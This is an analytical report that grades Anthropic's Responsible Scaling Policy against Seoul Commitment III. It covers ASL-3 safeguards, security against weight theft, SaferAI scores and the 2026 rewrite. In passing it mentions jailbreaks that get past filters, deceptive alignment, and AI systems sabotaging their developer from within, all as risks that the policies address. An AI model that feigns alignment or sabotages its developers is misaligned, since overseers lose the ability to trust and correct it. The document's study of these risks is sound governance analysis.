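# Anthropic and Seoul Commitment III: Explaining How Risk Mitigations Keep Risks Within Thresholds

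## What Commitment III asks and how the Seoul Tracker graded Anthropic

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are eight voluntary promises about how companies that build the most capable AI models will manage severe risks from them. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, with sixteen companies as signatories, including Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Under Commitment III, each company promises to explain how it will choose and implement mitigations (measures that reduce a risk) to keep risks within limits the company has set.

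Under the commitments, no one is responsible for checking whether companies keep them. In an early outside assessment in February 2025, the Seoul Tracker from The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, gave Anthropic a B-, the highest grade any company received. That grade covers the Seoul commitments as a whole, so judging Anthropic on mitigations in particular requires starting from the wording of Commitment III.

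### The summit, the signatories and the deadline

Seoul was the second in a series of government summits on AI. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, the first was held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, and the next in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, the companies agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit, to show how they had met the commitments. A safety framework is a company's written policy for finding and controlling such risks. Anthropic already had one, and the UK government's press release allowed for this by saying that companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already".

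The original signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, officials added more names to the UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts four later signatories in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), for a total of twenty.

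The governments' text describes the commitments as voluntary and has no penalty for breaking them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, welcomed the companies' promise to halt models that pose extreme risks, but added that the promises "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

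*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories without a published framework, including all three Chinese companies. This is consistent with METR's December 2025 survey, which lists twelve companies with published policies. Six of the original sixteen signatories are missing from that list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Anthropic's grade was the highest of the group, but simply having a policy already put it ahead of many signatories.

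### Four questions for a judge

In the governments' text, Commitment III is a single sentence requiring companies to "articulate how risk mitigations will be identified and implemented" in order "to keep risks within defined thresholds". The mitigations must include both safety measures, such as "modifying system behaviours", and security measures, such as "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's controls. "Unreleased" most naturally means that the company has not published the weights for download, so the term would still cover the weights of a model that millions of people use through the company's own service.

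The sentence breaks down into questions that a reader can put to any company's policy.

1. Does the policy explain how the company identifies mitigations? A bare list of safeguards falls short, since a reader could not tell why the company picked those ones or how it would find the right ones for a new danger.
2. Does it explain how the company implements them? The things to look for are a trigger, a point by which the safeguards must be working, and somebody with the job of getting them there.
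3. Does it explain why the mitigations would keep risk within the threshold? Suppose a filter blocks most requests for help with a biological weapon. "Most" may be nowhere near enough if a single success could kill thousands of people. The policy needs some standard of sufficiency and a way to test against it.
4. Does it cover both the behaviour of the system and the security of unreleased weights? A filter is useless against a thief who has copied the weights, and a well-guarded data centre is useless against a customer who gets dangerous help through the ordinary service.

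The question about sufficiency is the easiest for a company to avoid, because a lenient judge might read "to keep risks within defined thresholds" as only a statement of purpose. A company could then describe its safeguards and say they are meant to keep risk down. The neighbouring paragraphs favour a stricter reading, in which the company must explain why its safeguards are enough. Under Commitment I, companies should consider "the efficacy of implemented mitigations" when they assess risk, and under Commitment V they should have processes to monitor whether mitigations are adequate. A company that does both has the material for this explanation and little excuse for omitting it.

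Commitment III seems to require companies to implement their mitigations as well as explain them, though the wording leaves some doubt. It asks companies to "articulate" how they will keep risks within thresholds, and on the narrowest reading, publishing a good explanation is enough. But the explanation has to cover mitigations that the company "will" implement, so it would be false if the company never built them. Commitment VI also has companies adhere to the first five commitments and assign enough resources to do so. It therefore makes sense to read the policy first and then check whether the company did what it described.

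Under Commitment VII, companies must be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. The exception matters most for the protection of model weights, since a complete public account would help thieves steal them. It is a good reason for a grader to excuse missing technical details, but a poor one to excuse a policy that sets no security standard.

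### What belongs to Commitments II and IV

The paragraphs on either side of Commitment III deal with different duties, and public argument about AI companies' safety policies easily runs them together.

Under Commitment II, a company sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". It must explain how it arrived at them, give specific examples, and assess whether a model has breached them or is getting close. Commitment IV applies if a model's risks reach or pass the thresholds. The company must have processes for going ahead only if it judges that the residual risk, the risk left after mitigation, would stay below the thresholds. In the extreme, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

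A company may worry that its next model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Under Commitment II, it states how much help would be too much and tests the model for it. Under Commitment III, it explains which filters, access rules and weight protections it will use, and why they should be enough. Under Commitment IV, it states that it will withhold the model if those measures fall short.

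A promise to pause therefore cannot satisfy Commitment III by itself, because a company can promise to stop without explaining how it would make a model safe enough to continue. Weakening that promise directly harms a company's compliance with Commitment IV. It harms compliance with Commitment III only if the company relied partly on the pause to ensure that mitigations were in place on time.

However, a failure under Commitment II also affects Commitment III, because nobody can show that safeguards keep a risk below a threshold that is too vague to identify. The governments' text sets a minimum standard for thresholds: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

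### The clause that lets approaches change

Under the preamble to the May 2024 commitments, companies' approaches to all eight paragraphs "may evolve in the future" because the science is still developing. The condition is that companies "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates".

Rewriting a safety policy therefore doesn't in itself break the Seoul commitments, provided that the company announces and explains the change. The clause doesn't require the new approach to be as strict as the old one, which is a large gap. But it only allows changes to the company's approach to the commitments, not to the commitments themselves, so the company must still answer each of the four questions above in its rewritten policy. A company that openly announced it had stopped explaining its mitigations, and argued well for that decision, would satisfy the clause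 on change but still fail Commitment III.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The document to judge is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models, first published in September 2023. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* web page lists the Seoul commitments among those related to the RSP. It also describes a separate framework that Anthropic uses to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI.

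The RSP in force when the Paris deadline arrived dated from October 2024 and was built on capability thresholds and AI Safety Levels (Anthropic, 2024). A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger mitigations, such as the ability to help develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or to carry out research and development autonomously. An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a numbered set of safeguards. ASL-2 was the baseline for the models of the time, and ASL-3 was the next, stricter set, with deployment safeguards to limit misuse and security safeguards to protect model weights from theft. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as lightly revised in version 2.1 of March 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds that ASL-2 was appropriate. It could also deploy a model that had crossed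 a threshold, once the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment was complete.

This design sits a little awkwardly with the words of Commitment III. The Seoul text is about keeping *risks* within thresholds, whereas Anthropic's thresholds measure *capabilities*, and no filter or lock brings a model back below a capability threshold once it has crossed. The governments allowed for this by letting companies define thresholds through capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or other factors. But it changes what the explanation has to show. For a policy of Anthropic's kind, keeping risk within the threshold has to mean that, for a model with the dangerous ability, the required safeguards bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describe the older RSP in much those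 terms, as a set of capability levels with the mitigations needed to keep risk acceptable at each. (Anthropic replaced that structure in 2026.)

Anthropic had accepted the demanding reading before Seoul, so it has little ground to object if a grader asks why its safeguards should be expected to work. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, published on 20 May 2024, the day before the governments announced the commitments, the company promised to define the mitigations in the ASL-3 standard and also to "detail and follow an assurance process to validate the standard's effectiveness".

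### The Seoul Tracker

Tyler Johnston, executive director of The Midas Project, launched the tracker on 10 February 2025, the first day of the Paris summit. The nonprofit issued a press release on 19 February. According to The Midas Project, ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the Seoul promise. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

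The tracker's method is only partly clear. The Midas Project describes it as an assessment of "the five key components" of the pledge. In a post announcing the launch, Johnston called the tracker "one opinionated take" on the quality of the companies' written policies and, where there was evidence, on how well the companies had carried them out. Johnston also asked people not to take the grades too seriously and invited corrections. Neither the post nor the press release contains a scoring formula or any sign that a second person graded the policies independently. The B- is best read as the considered opinion of an informed critic whose organisation campaigns for stricter corporate safety practices.

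The tracker seems to score fulfilment and quality separately, so a company can fulfil the commitment with a mediocre policy. Johnston wrote of being disappointed by "both compliance and quality", and the published results include both letter grades and a count of companies that kept their promises. ITU reports that six companies fully met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short. The last two groups add up to the ten in the press release. Neither ITU nor the press release names the six that complied. Anthropic was very probably one of them, since no company had a better grade. If so, its B- reflects the quality of a policy that had every required component.

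The Seoul Tracker's grade for Anthropic on Commitment III, and the reasoning behind it, could not be confirmed. The press release, Johnston's post and ITU's summary give only the overall results. The tracker's five components may well be Commitments I to V, the five paragraphs on identifying and managing risk, in which case Commitment III has its own entry. Anthropic's overall B- does not indicate its grade on this commitment, since it could reflect strong marks on mitigations and weak ones on thresholds, or the reverse.

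The Midas Project's only criticism in the press release that bears on mitigations was that risk thresholds across all the companies were "vague and non-comprehensive". That complaint falls under Commitment II, but for the reason given earlier, vague thresholds limit how well any company could answer the question about sufficiency. Johnston was blunter in the launch post, writing that most of the diversity between policies was "in how vague they can be while claiming to manage risks". The Midas Project also noted in the press release that several companies, including Anthropic, had addressed dangers that safety experts had warned about, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that act autonomously, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals.

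A later report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, had similar results. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic again came first in the July 2026 edition of the institute's AI Safety Index, with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. The index is broader than the Seoul commitments, so the drop from B- to C+ does not measure a decline. Both results suggest that Anthropic's rank makes its performance look better than it is.

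Johnston planned to keep the tracker up to date "for the foreseeable future", but it is not established whether Anthropic's grade changed after February 2025. ITU's report, which cites other web pages accessed in June 2025, gives the same totals as the February press release, but this is weak evidence that any one company's grade stayed the same. The B- applies to the RSP of October 2024.

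## Checking the policy that was graded: the ASL-3 safeguards of 2024 and 2025

The Midas Project (2025) gave a B- to version 2.0 of the RSP, which took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic revised it on 31 March 2025 (version 2.1) and 14 May 2025 (version 2.2) but kept its design of capability thresholds tied to ASL safeguards.

The policy does fairly well on three of the four questions that Commitment III raises. It has a clear trigger for stronger safeguards, a named officer in charge of them, and separate standards for misuse and theft. It is weakest on sufficiency, because Anthropic described the kind of evidence it would need but not how much would be enough.

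Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are the best worked example because they are the only danger in version 2.0 with both a threshold and a complete set of required safeguards.

### From the threshold to the safeguards

A model crosses the CBRN threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. Anthropic says in an appendix that it would judge this by comparing what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes that the attackers have funding and up to a year, but start with no specialist expertise. Because the comparison is tied to 2023, the threshold doesn't rise as other companies' models become more helpful to attackers.

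Anthropic admitted it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It treated its more detailed list of worrying abilities as sensitive and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

The requirements described so far fall under Commitment II. Commitment III begins to apply with the trigger for thorough testing. Anthropic had to test a model thoroughly once it was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through full testing. That meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements made after training. Testers had to use versions of the model without safety training, since an attacker might remove or bypass it.

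If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Safeguards could therefore become mandatory before anyone had proved the danger, which is a strong answer to the question about implementation.

A model over the CBRN threshold needed both the ASL-3 Deployment Standard and the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic reasoned that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage, and saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much. This partly explains how it identified the mitigations, since both standards mainly target the non-state attackers such a model would help most.

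### What the two standards require

To meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards would withstand persistent attempts to misuse the dangerous ability. The standard has seven criteria, shortened here:

1. Threat modeling: make a compelling case that Anthropic has mapped the ways an adversary could catastrophically misuse the system, and revise the map as needed.
2. Defense in depth: build several layers of protection, so that one layer can catch what another misses.
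3. Red-teaming: have testers play the attacker, and show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to obtain seriously dangerous help with any consistency.
4. Rapid remediation: show that Anthropic will find and fix breaches, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), before they meaningfully help an attacker cause a catastrophe.
5. Monitoring: specify in advance what evidence would show that risk is within the accepted range, and review the system regularly.
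6. Trusted users: set criteria for giving vetted users a version with fewer safeguards, and show that other controls give equal assurance.
7. Third-party environments: document how models will meet the other criteria when they run on a partner's systems.

The ASL-3 Security Standard called for a high level of protection against most attempts to steal model weights. It has four criteria:

1. Threat modeling: use established methods to link threats, sensitive assets and routes of attack, and plan how to update the analysis.
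2. Security frameworks: follow industry standards and extend them where necessary. This covers access controls, the security of software and hardware supplies, monitoring, existing guidance and staffing. Anthropic expected security work to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.
3. Audits: develop plans to audit the security programme and report the findings to management. Anthropic expected these to include independent checks and attacks staged by outside experts.
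4. Third-party environments: document how the weights will stay protected on a partner's systems.

Having both standards is a full answer to the question about covering system behaviour as well as weights.

Anthropic also said that the Security Standard was meant to stop theft of the model's weights by attackers including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state hackers using broad, untargeted methods. It did not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic excluded these groups because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. It is sensible to base security on who would gain from stealing the weights, but this assumes that a state that stole them would not pass them on.

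### Deciding whether the safeguards are enough

For the CBRN example, Anthropic had to write a Safeguards Report explaining what safeguards it had built and why they met the standards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, made the final decision. They had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, before going ahead. Anthropic would re-approve the safeguards at least once a year. It also promised to commission an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes".

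This process goes further than stating that safeguards are meant to keep risk down, because it gives a way to judge whether they are sufficient. But it has no pass mark. In a footnote to the red-teaming criterion, Anthropic said it had deliberately left open the hours of testing, the testers' level of access and the pass-fail criteria, because the right mark would depend partly on how well it could monitor misuse and how fast it could respond. That is fair, since an occasional filter failure may be tolerable if staff fix it within an hour but not if they take six weeks. However, Anthropic could have set a target for the whole system, such as a maximum time from breach to repair. Without one, honest people could disagree about whether the same test results showed that attackers were "highly unlikely" to succeed.

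The red-teaming criterion has a subtler weakness. It measures how much the model helps an attacker "relative to other available tools", while the CBRN threshold uses a fixed 2023 baseline. If a rival released a dangerous model with poor safeguards, the same harmful help from Claude would count for less, and Anthropic could meet the criterion with weaker protection.

Anthropic openly applied similar logic in another footnote. If another developer passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this created a serious risk for the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Much of the explanation that Commitment III asks for could therefore have stopped applying because of a competitor's weak safeguards.

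### If the safeguards were not ready

If the ASL-3 safeguards were unfinished and Anthropic could not rule out that a model had crossed the CBRN threshold, Version 2.0 called first for interim measures that gave the same level of assurance but were quicker to set up. Anthropic could block certain responses, switch to a weaker model for questions about biology, or move the weights to an isolated network.

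If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from service and replace it with one below the threshold. If the risk was theft, it had to delete the weights. It also had to stop training any model of equal or greater ability until the Security Standard was in place, but it could continue training without the Deployment Standard. Anthropic expected to rarely need to withdraw a model or delete weights.

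Withdrawal and pauses belong mainly to Commitment IV, but the interim measures count towards Commitment III because they explain how Anthropic would manage the risk while it built the full safeguards. Their weakness is that Anthropic promised to "act promptly" but set no deadline, so a model already in public use could have stayed in use for an unspecified period while staff arranged interim protection.

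### Binding outcomes and non-binding plans

Version 2.0 replaced the earlier policy's list of specific operational and technical measures for ASL-3 with standards to meet. It left the choice of measures open so that Anthropic could adapt "more flexibly" as it learned more about risks and possible safeguards.

On its web page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also admitted several shortfalls in the first year of its 2023 policy and drew a lesson about flexibility from them. For instance, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left basic prompting techniques out of some tests. All of these shortfalls concerned testing, so they are better evidence for flexible testing rules than for flexible safeguards. The general argument for flexibility is still sound, because attackers change their methods and a fixed list of filters could tie Anthropic to tools that no longer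 worked.

The cost is that outsiders cannot tell from the policy what Anthropic will build. The updates page partly makes up for this with what Anthropic called "non-binding descriptions" of its planned ASL-3 safeguards, dated the same day as version 2.0. For deployment, it planned four layers:

- access controls, with extra vetting for partners who need looser safeguards;
- classifiers (smaller AI models that flag dangerous content) that check prompts and answers in real time;
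- slower monitoring after the fact, in which a cheap model might scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model;
- detection of jailbreaks that got through, with procedures for patching them quickly.

The page lists 17 security controls. Some are routine, such as keeping staff laptops up to date. Others specifically address the theft of model weights. For example, Anthropic planned to require more than one person's approval for access to the weights and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

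Unlike the policy, the page didn't bind Anthropic. The company could have dropped the fake weights or redesigned the classifiers without breaking the RSP, as long as it still met the criteria. Commitment III asks companies to "articulate" how they will implement mitigations and doesn't require everything to be in one document, so the page deserves credit for explaining the mitigations, though not for committing Anthropic to them.

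### SaferAI's scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quantifies what the policy itself lacked. The study, from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, assesses twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

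The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so its results apply only approximately to the policy that received the B-. Anthropic came first with 34%, against a median of 18%. OpenAI was one point behind, but that gap means little, especially as an appendix gives Anthropic 35%. The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding, but a company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 51%.

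The scores most relevant to Commitment III are these:

| What the researchers scored | Anthropic | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk treatment overall | 41% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Security measures | 40% | 74% (Amazon) |
| Deployment measures | 40% | 40% (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) |
| Measures against loss of control | 14% | 30% (OpenAI) |
| Evidence that security measures are sufficient | 25% | 50% (Amazon) |
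| Evidence that deployment measures are sufficient | 25% | 25% (six companies) |
| Justification that thresholds and safeguards together keep risk tolerable | 10% or below | 50% (Google DeepMind) |

Anthropic does respectably at describing its measures but badly at showing in advance that they would be enough, which matches a direct reading of the policy. It also lost marks for moving from specific measures to outcomes. Stelling and colleagues noted that it described its ASL-2 measures in detail but its ASL-3 measures only as high-level results. Amazon earned its 74% with nearly three pages on its security systems, including its encryption standards.

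The study measures whether commitments are present, and it states that it can't detect well-documented but ineffective processes. It also assessed only the frameworks themselves, so Anthropic presumably got no credit for its page of planned safeguards. No company scored above 10% on measurable targets for deployment safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Anthropic's lack of a pass mark was thus part of an industry-wide failing, but it is still just as much a gap under Commitment III.

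### The unwritten ASL-4 standard

Critics could also object that Anthropic left the safeguards above ASL-3 largely unspecified. Version 2.0 had no thresholds for ASL-4, though Anthropic said it was working on them. In version 2.1, Anthropic added the CBRN-4 threshold, for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and split its threshold for automated AI research into AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. It expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 safeguards, but left their content to "a future update". The only firm detail it gave was that ASL-4 security should protect model weights from theft by state-level attackers.

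At the same time, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It said in the changelog that the promise added needless complexity because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

That is a decent argument about how to organise thresholds, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had no worked-out safeguards for CBRN-4, a threshold it had already defined. Anthropic's better defence is that it also promised in version 2.1 to describe the required safeguards before training or deploying any model that reached the threshold. This at least set a deadline, and detailed plans for models that don't yet exist may become outdated. The omission was tolerable in February 2025, when all of Anthropic's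 models were still under ASL-2, but harder to excuse once Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 and ASL-4 became the next step.

In versions 2.0 to 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic listed cyberattacks as a danger to keep assessing but set no threshold and required no safeguards. It promised testing and said it would consider limiting access to models with advanced abilities. Because Commitment III concerns how mitigations keep risks within thresholds, the lack of a threshold left very little to judge.

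### The narrower rule on insiders

In the same month that Anthropic first activated ASL-3, version 2.2 weakened the Security Standard by no longer requiring protection against the employees best placed to steal model weights. Version 2.0 had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people with standing access to systems that process model weights, or the ability to request temporary access. The standard still required protection against other employees.

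Anthropic argued that the danger behind the CBRN threshold comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, than from theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. It added that the risks from automated AI research mostly involve AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require stolen weights.

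The argument about jailbreaks is only partly convincing. One employee who put the weights online could give a very large number of people a model without safeguards. Anthropic noted elsewhere in the policy that users with the weights could probably remove safeguards by further training. Anthropic may still be right that a jailbreak is more likely than such a leak, but it published no estimate of either risk.

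Anthropic publicly recorded the change and its reasons, so it met the Seoul condition on changing approach. The timing is more troubling. Stelling and colleagues warn that when a company changes its framework near a high-stakes release, outsiders struggle to tell whether it is applying what it has learned or weakening the framework. They cite as an example a May 2025 article by the journalist Garrison Lovely, which was headlined with the accusation that Anthropic was "quietly backpedalling" on safety.

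### High thresholds and unclear language

In February 2025, The Midas Project complained that companies' risk thresholds were vague, and this applies to Anthropic's policy too. Some of Anthropic's thresholds also look too high. This mainly concerns Commitment II, but it also affects mitigations, because setting a threshold too high delays the safeguards tied to it.

The thresholds for AI research were especially high. A model reached AI R&D-4 only if it could "fully automate" the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, so one that did nine-tenths of the job would fall short. AI R&D-5 required AI progress to speed up enough that one year brought as much progress as two average years between 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year on average, by multiplying 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements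 after training (an informal estimate). Two years of that growth in one year would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

Two features of the policy softened this. Anthropic had to start testing for these thresholds once a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. It also had to assume that a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise, so the practical threshold was lower than the written one.

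For weapons, the problem is more that the thresholds leave a gap. CBRN-3 (the original CBRN threshold's name from version 2.1 onwards) concerns people with basic training, and CBRN-4 concerns state programmes with expert teams. Read literally, neither threshold would be crossed by a model that greatly helped a lone virologist but was too technical for an undergraduate.

The charge of vagueness is correct for the most important definition in the policy. The main text defines the CBRN threshold as help to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, while the appendix defines it as help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. With "and", a model might have to assist with the whole path to an attack to meet the threshold, while with "or", help at a single stage is enough. Anthropic promised that the Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive would settle unintended ambiguities and that it would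 aim to clarify them in the next update, but version 2.2 still contained both wordings.

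## Checking the policy now in force: the 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy on which its B- grade was based with version 3.0 of the RSP, a complete rewrite. It had revised the new policy four times by July. The latest known version, 3.4, has been in effect since 8 July 2026.

The result on Commitment III is mixed. Anthropic still promises specific safeguards against people who want to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For more dangerous systems, it describes what would keep the risk low but doesn't promise to do it.

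### A plan beside a recommendation

The centre of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a table of four thresholds. Next to each one, Anthropic puts its own plan and then the mitigations it thinks every leading developer would need. It expects to carry out its plan regardless of what other companies do, but says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In shortened form:

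| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons: significant help to people with basic technical training | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons: a substitute for world-leading specialists | Apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same kind of argument, but covering well-resourced attackers; security probably near RAND SL4 |
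| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: systems with enough access and ability to commit serious sabotage | Report on the systems' abilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that the systems won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research and development (R&D): AI that replaces or greatly speeds up top research teams | Security research, logging, alignment assessments, red-teaming and Risk Reports | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, insiders and the models' own goals; security probably near RAND SL4 |

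RAND, an American research organisation, ranks the security of model weights on a scale from SL1 to SL5. Williams and Freund describe SL4 as protection against theft by state-level adversaries.

The table covers fewer dangers than the old policy did. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, and its references to cyberattacks, without explanation. They suggest Anthropic may have judged these unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That may be the reason, but readers can no longer learn from the policy which mitigations apply to these dangers.

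### Known chemical and biological weapons

In the first row, the mitigation is closely tied to the threshold. Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must keep protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3. Its classifiers must be at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it built for ASL-3. Anthropic also lists threat intelligence and bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding jailbreaks, alongside the access controls, red-teaming and security controls it had already planned in 2024.

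Anthropic may change the details but promises to keep the protections equally robust and to publish updates. It expects to meet the industry recommendation "continuously", though it won't guarantee this because attackers adapt.

This row covers all four questions about as well as the old policy did, and it also sets a minimum quality for the filters, which the old policy lacked. But that minimum doesn't set a maximum level of risk. Filters that were good enough for one model may be too weak for a later one that gives attackers better help each time they get through.

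Anthropic also leaves the standard of sufficiency incomplete. It requires that attackers not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but doesn't say compared with what. The old CBRN threshold used the online resources of 2023 as its baseline, while version 3.4 mentions a 2023 baseline only as an example in the row on novel weapons. However, Anthropic has removed the old conflict between "and" and "or" in its definition of the threshold by keeping only the narrower wording, "create/obtain and deploy".

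The link is already weaker for novel weapons. A model reaches this threshold if a team with millions of dollars could use it to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in developing something as deadly as COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic recommends protection that even such a team could not reliably get around. It plans to extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses, although it designed ASL-3 mainly to stop less capable attackers. Anthropic says it expects to meet the recommendation in the first row, but does not say so for this one.

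### Automated research

The gap is widest in the last row. For now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research, and a model can cross the threshold in two ways. The first is that it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. The second is that the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and the doubling seems likely to lead to even faster progress. In Anthropic's example, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold.

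Once AI is this capable, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument for three claims. The first is that no user or thief, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The second is that the same is true of every insider, including the chief executive. The third is that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

Anthropic's plan has something for each of these points, but nothing that has to reach the recommended level:

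- Against theft by states, it will complete "moonshot" research projects on unprecedented levels of security. It could do this and find that none of the ideas work.
- Against insiders, it will log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for trouble. This may catch a rogue employee, but the recommendation calls for controls that stop one.
- Against dangerous goals in the models, it will carry out systematic alignment assessments, partly by examining the models' internal workings.
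- Against jailbreaks, it will build internal red-teaming that beats its bug bounty programme.

Anthropic does "broadly expect to lead the industry" in reducing these risks, but the best protection in the industry could still fall well short of SL4. Anthropic also says it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced on its own. It has therefore explained what would be enough but declined to promise it. The problem is now current, because Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met the threshold.

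The rewrite also removed a lower threshold, AI R&D-4, at an awkward time. Under the old policy, once a model reached this threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had mitigated the risks from misaligned models. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling out AI R&D-4 was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished both the threshold and the requirement to write the case.

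Anthropic has twice clarified the remaining threshold, each time choosing the reading that is harder to meet. In April it explained that AI would have to double the pace of progress, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that steady progress doesn't count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic writes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds with milder requirements, but it has not done so.

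### Why a "strong argument" replaced the list of controls

Anthropic still uses ASL labels for the safeguards it has in place. It no longer tries to list controls for future models in advance, an approach it now considers "overly rigid". It says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which mitigations will then make it safe. A developer should instead argue that certain attackers, or the AI systems themselves, won't cause a catastrophe, using whatever mix of controls supports the argument.

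This suits Commitment III in one respect. In an argument of this kind, a company has to address whether its measures are enough, which it could avoid by simply completing a checklist. The drawback is that "strong" has no definition, so whether an argument qualifies depends on who judges it. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

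Under Anthropic's own policy, though, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Outside review is required only if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated AI research threshold and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't properly assess it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, a power it gained in April 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the second of two posts on the rewrite, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concludes that with this much flexibility "the central principle is trust".

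### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

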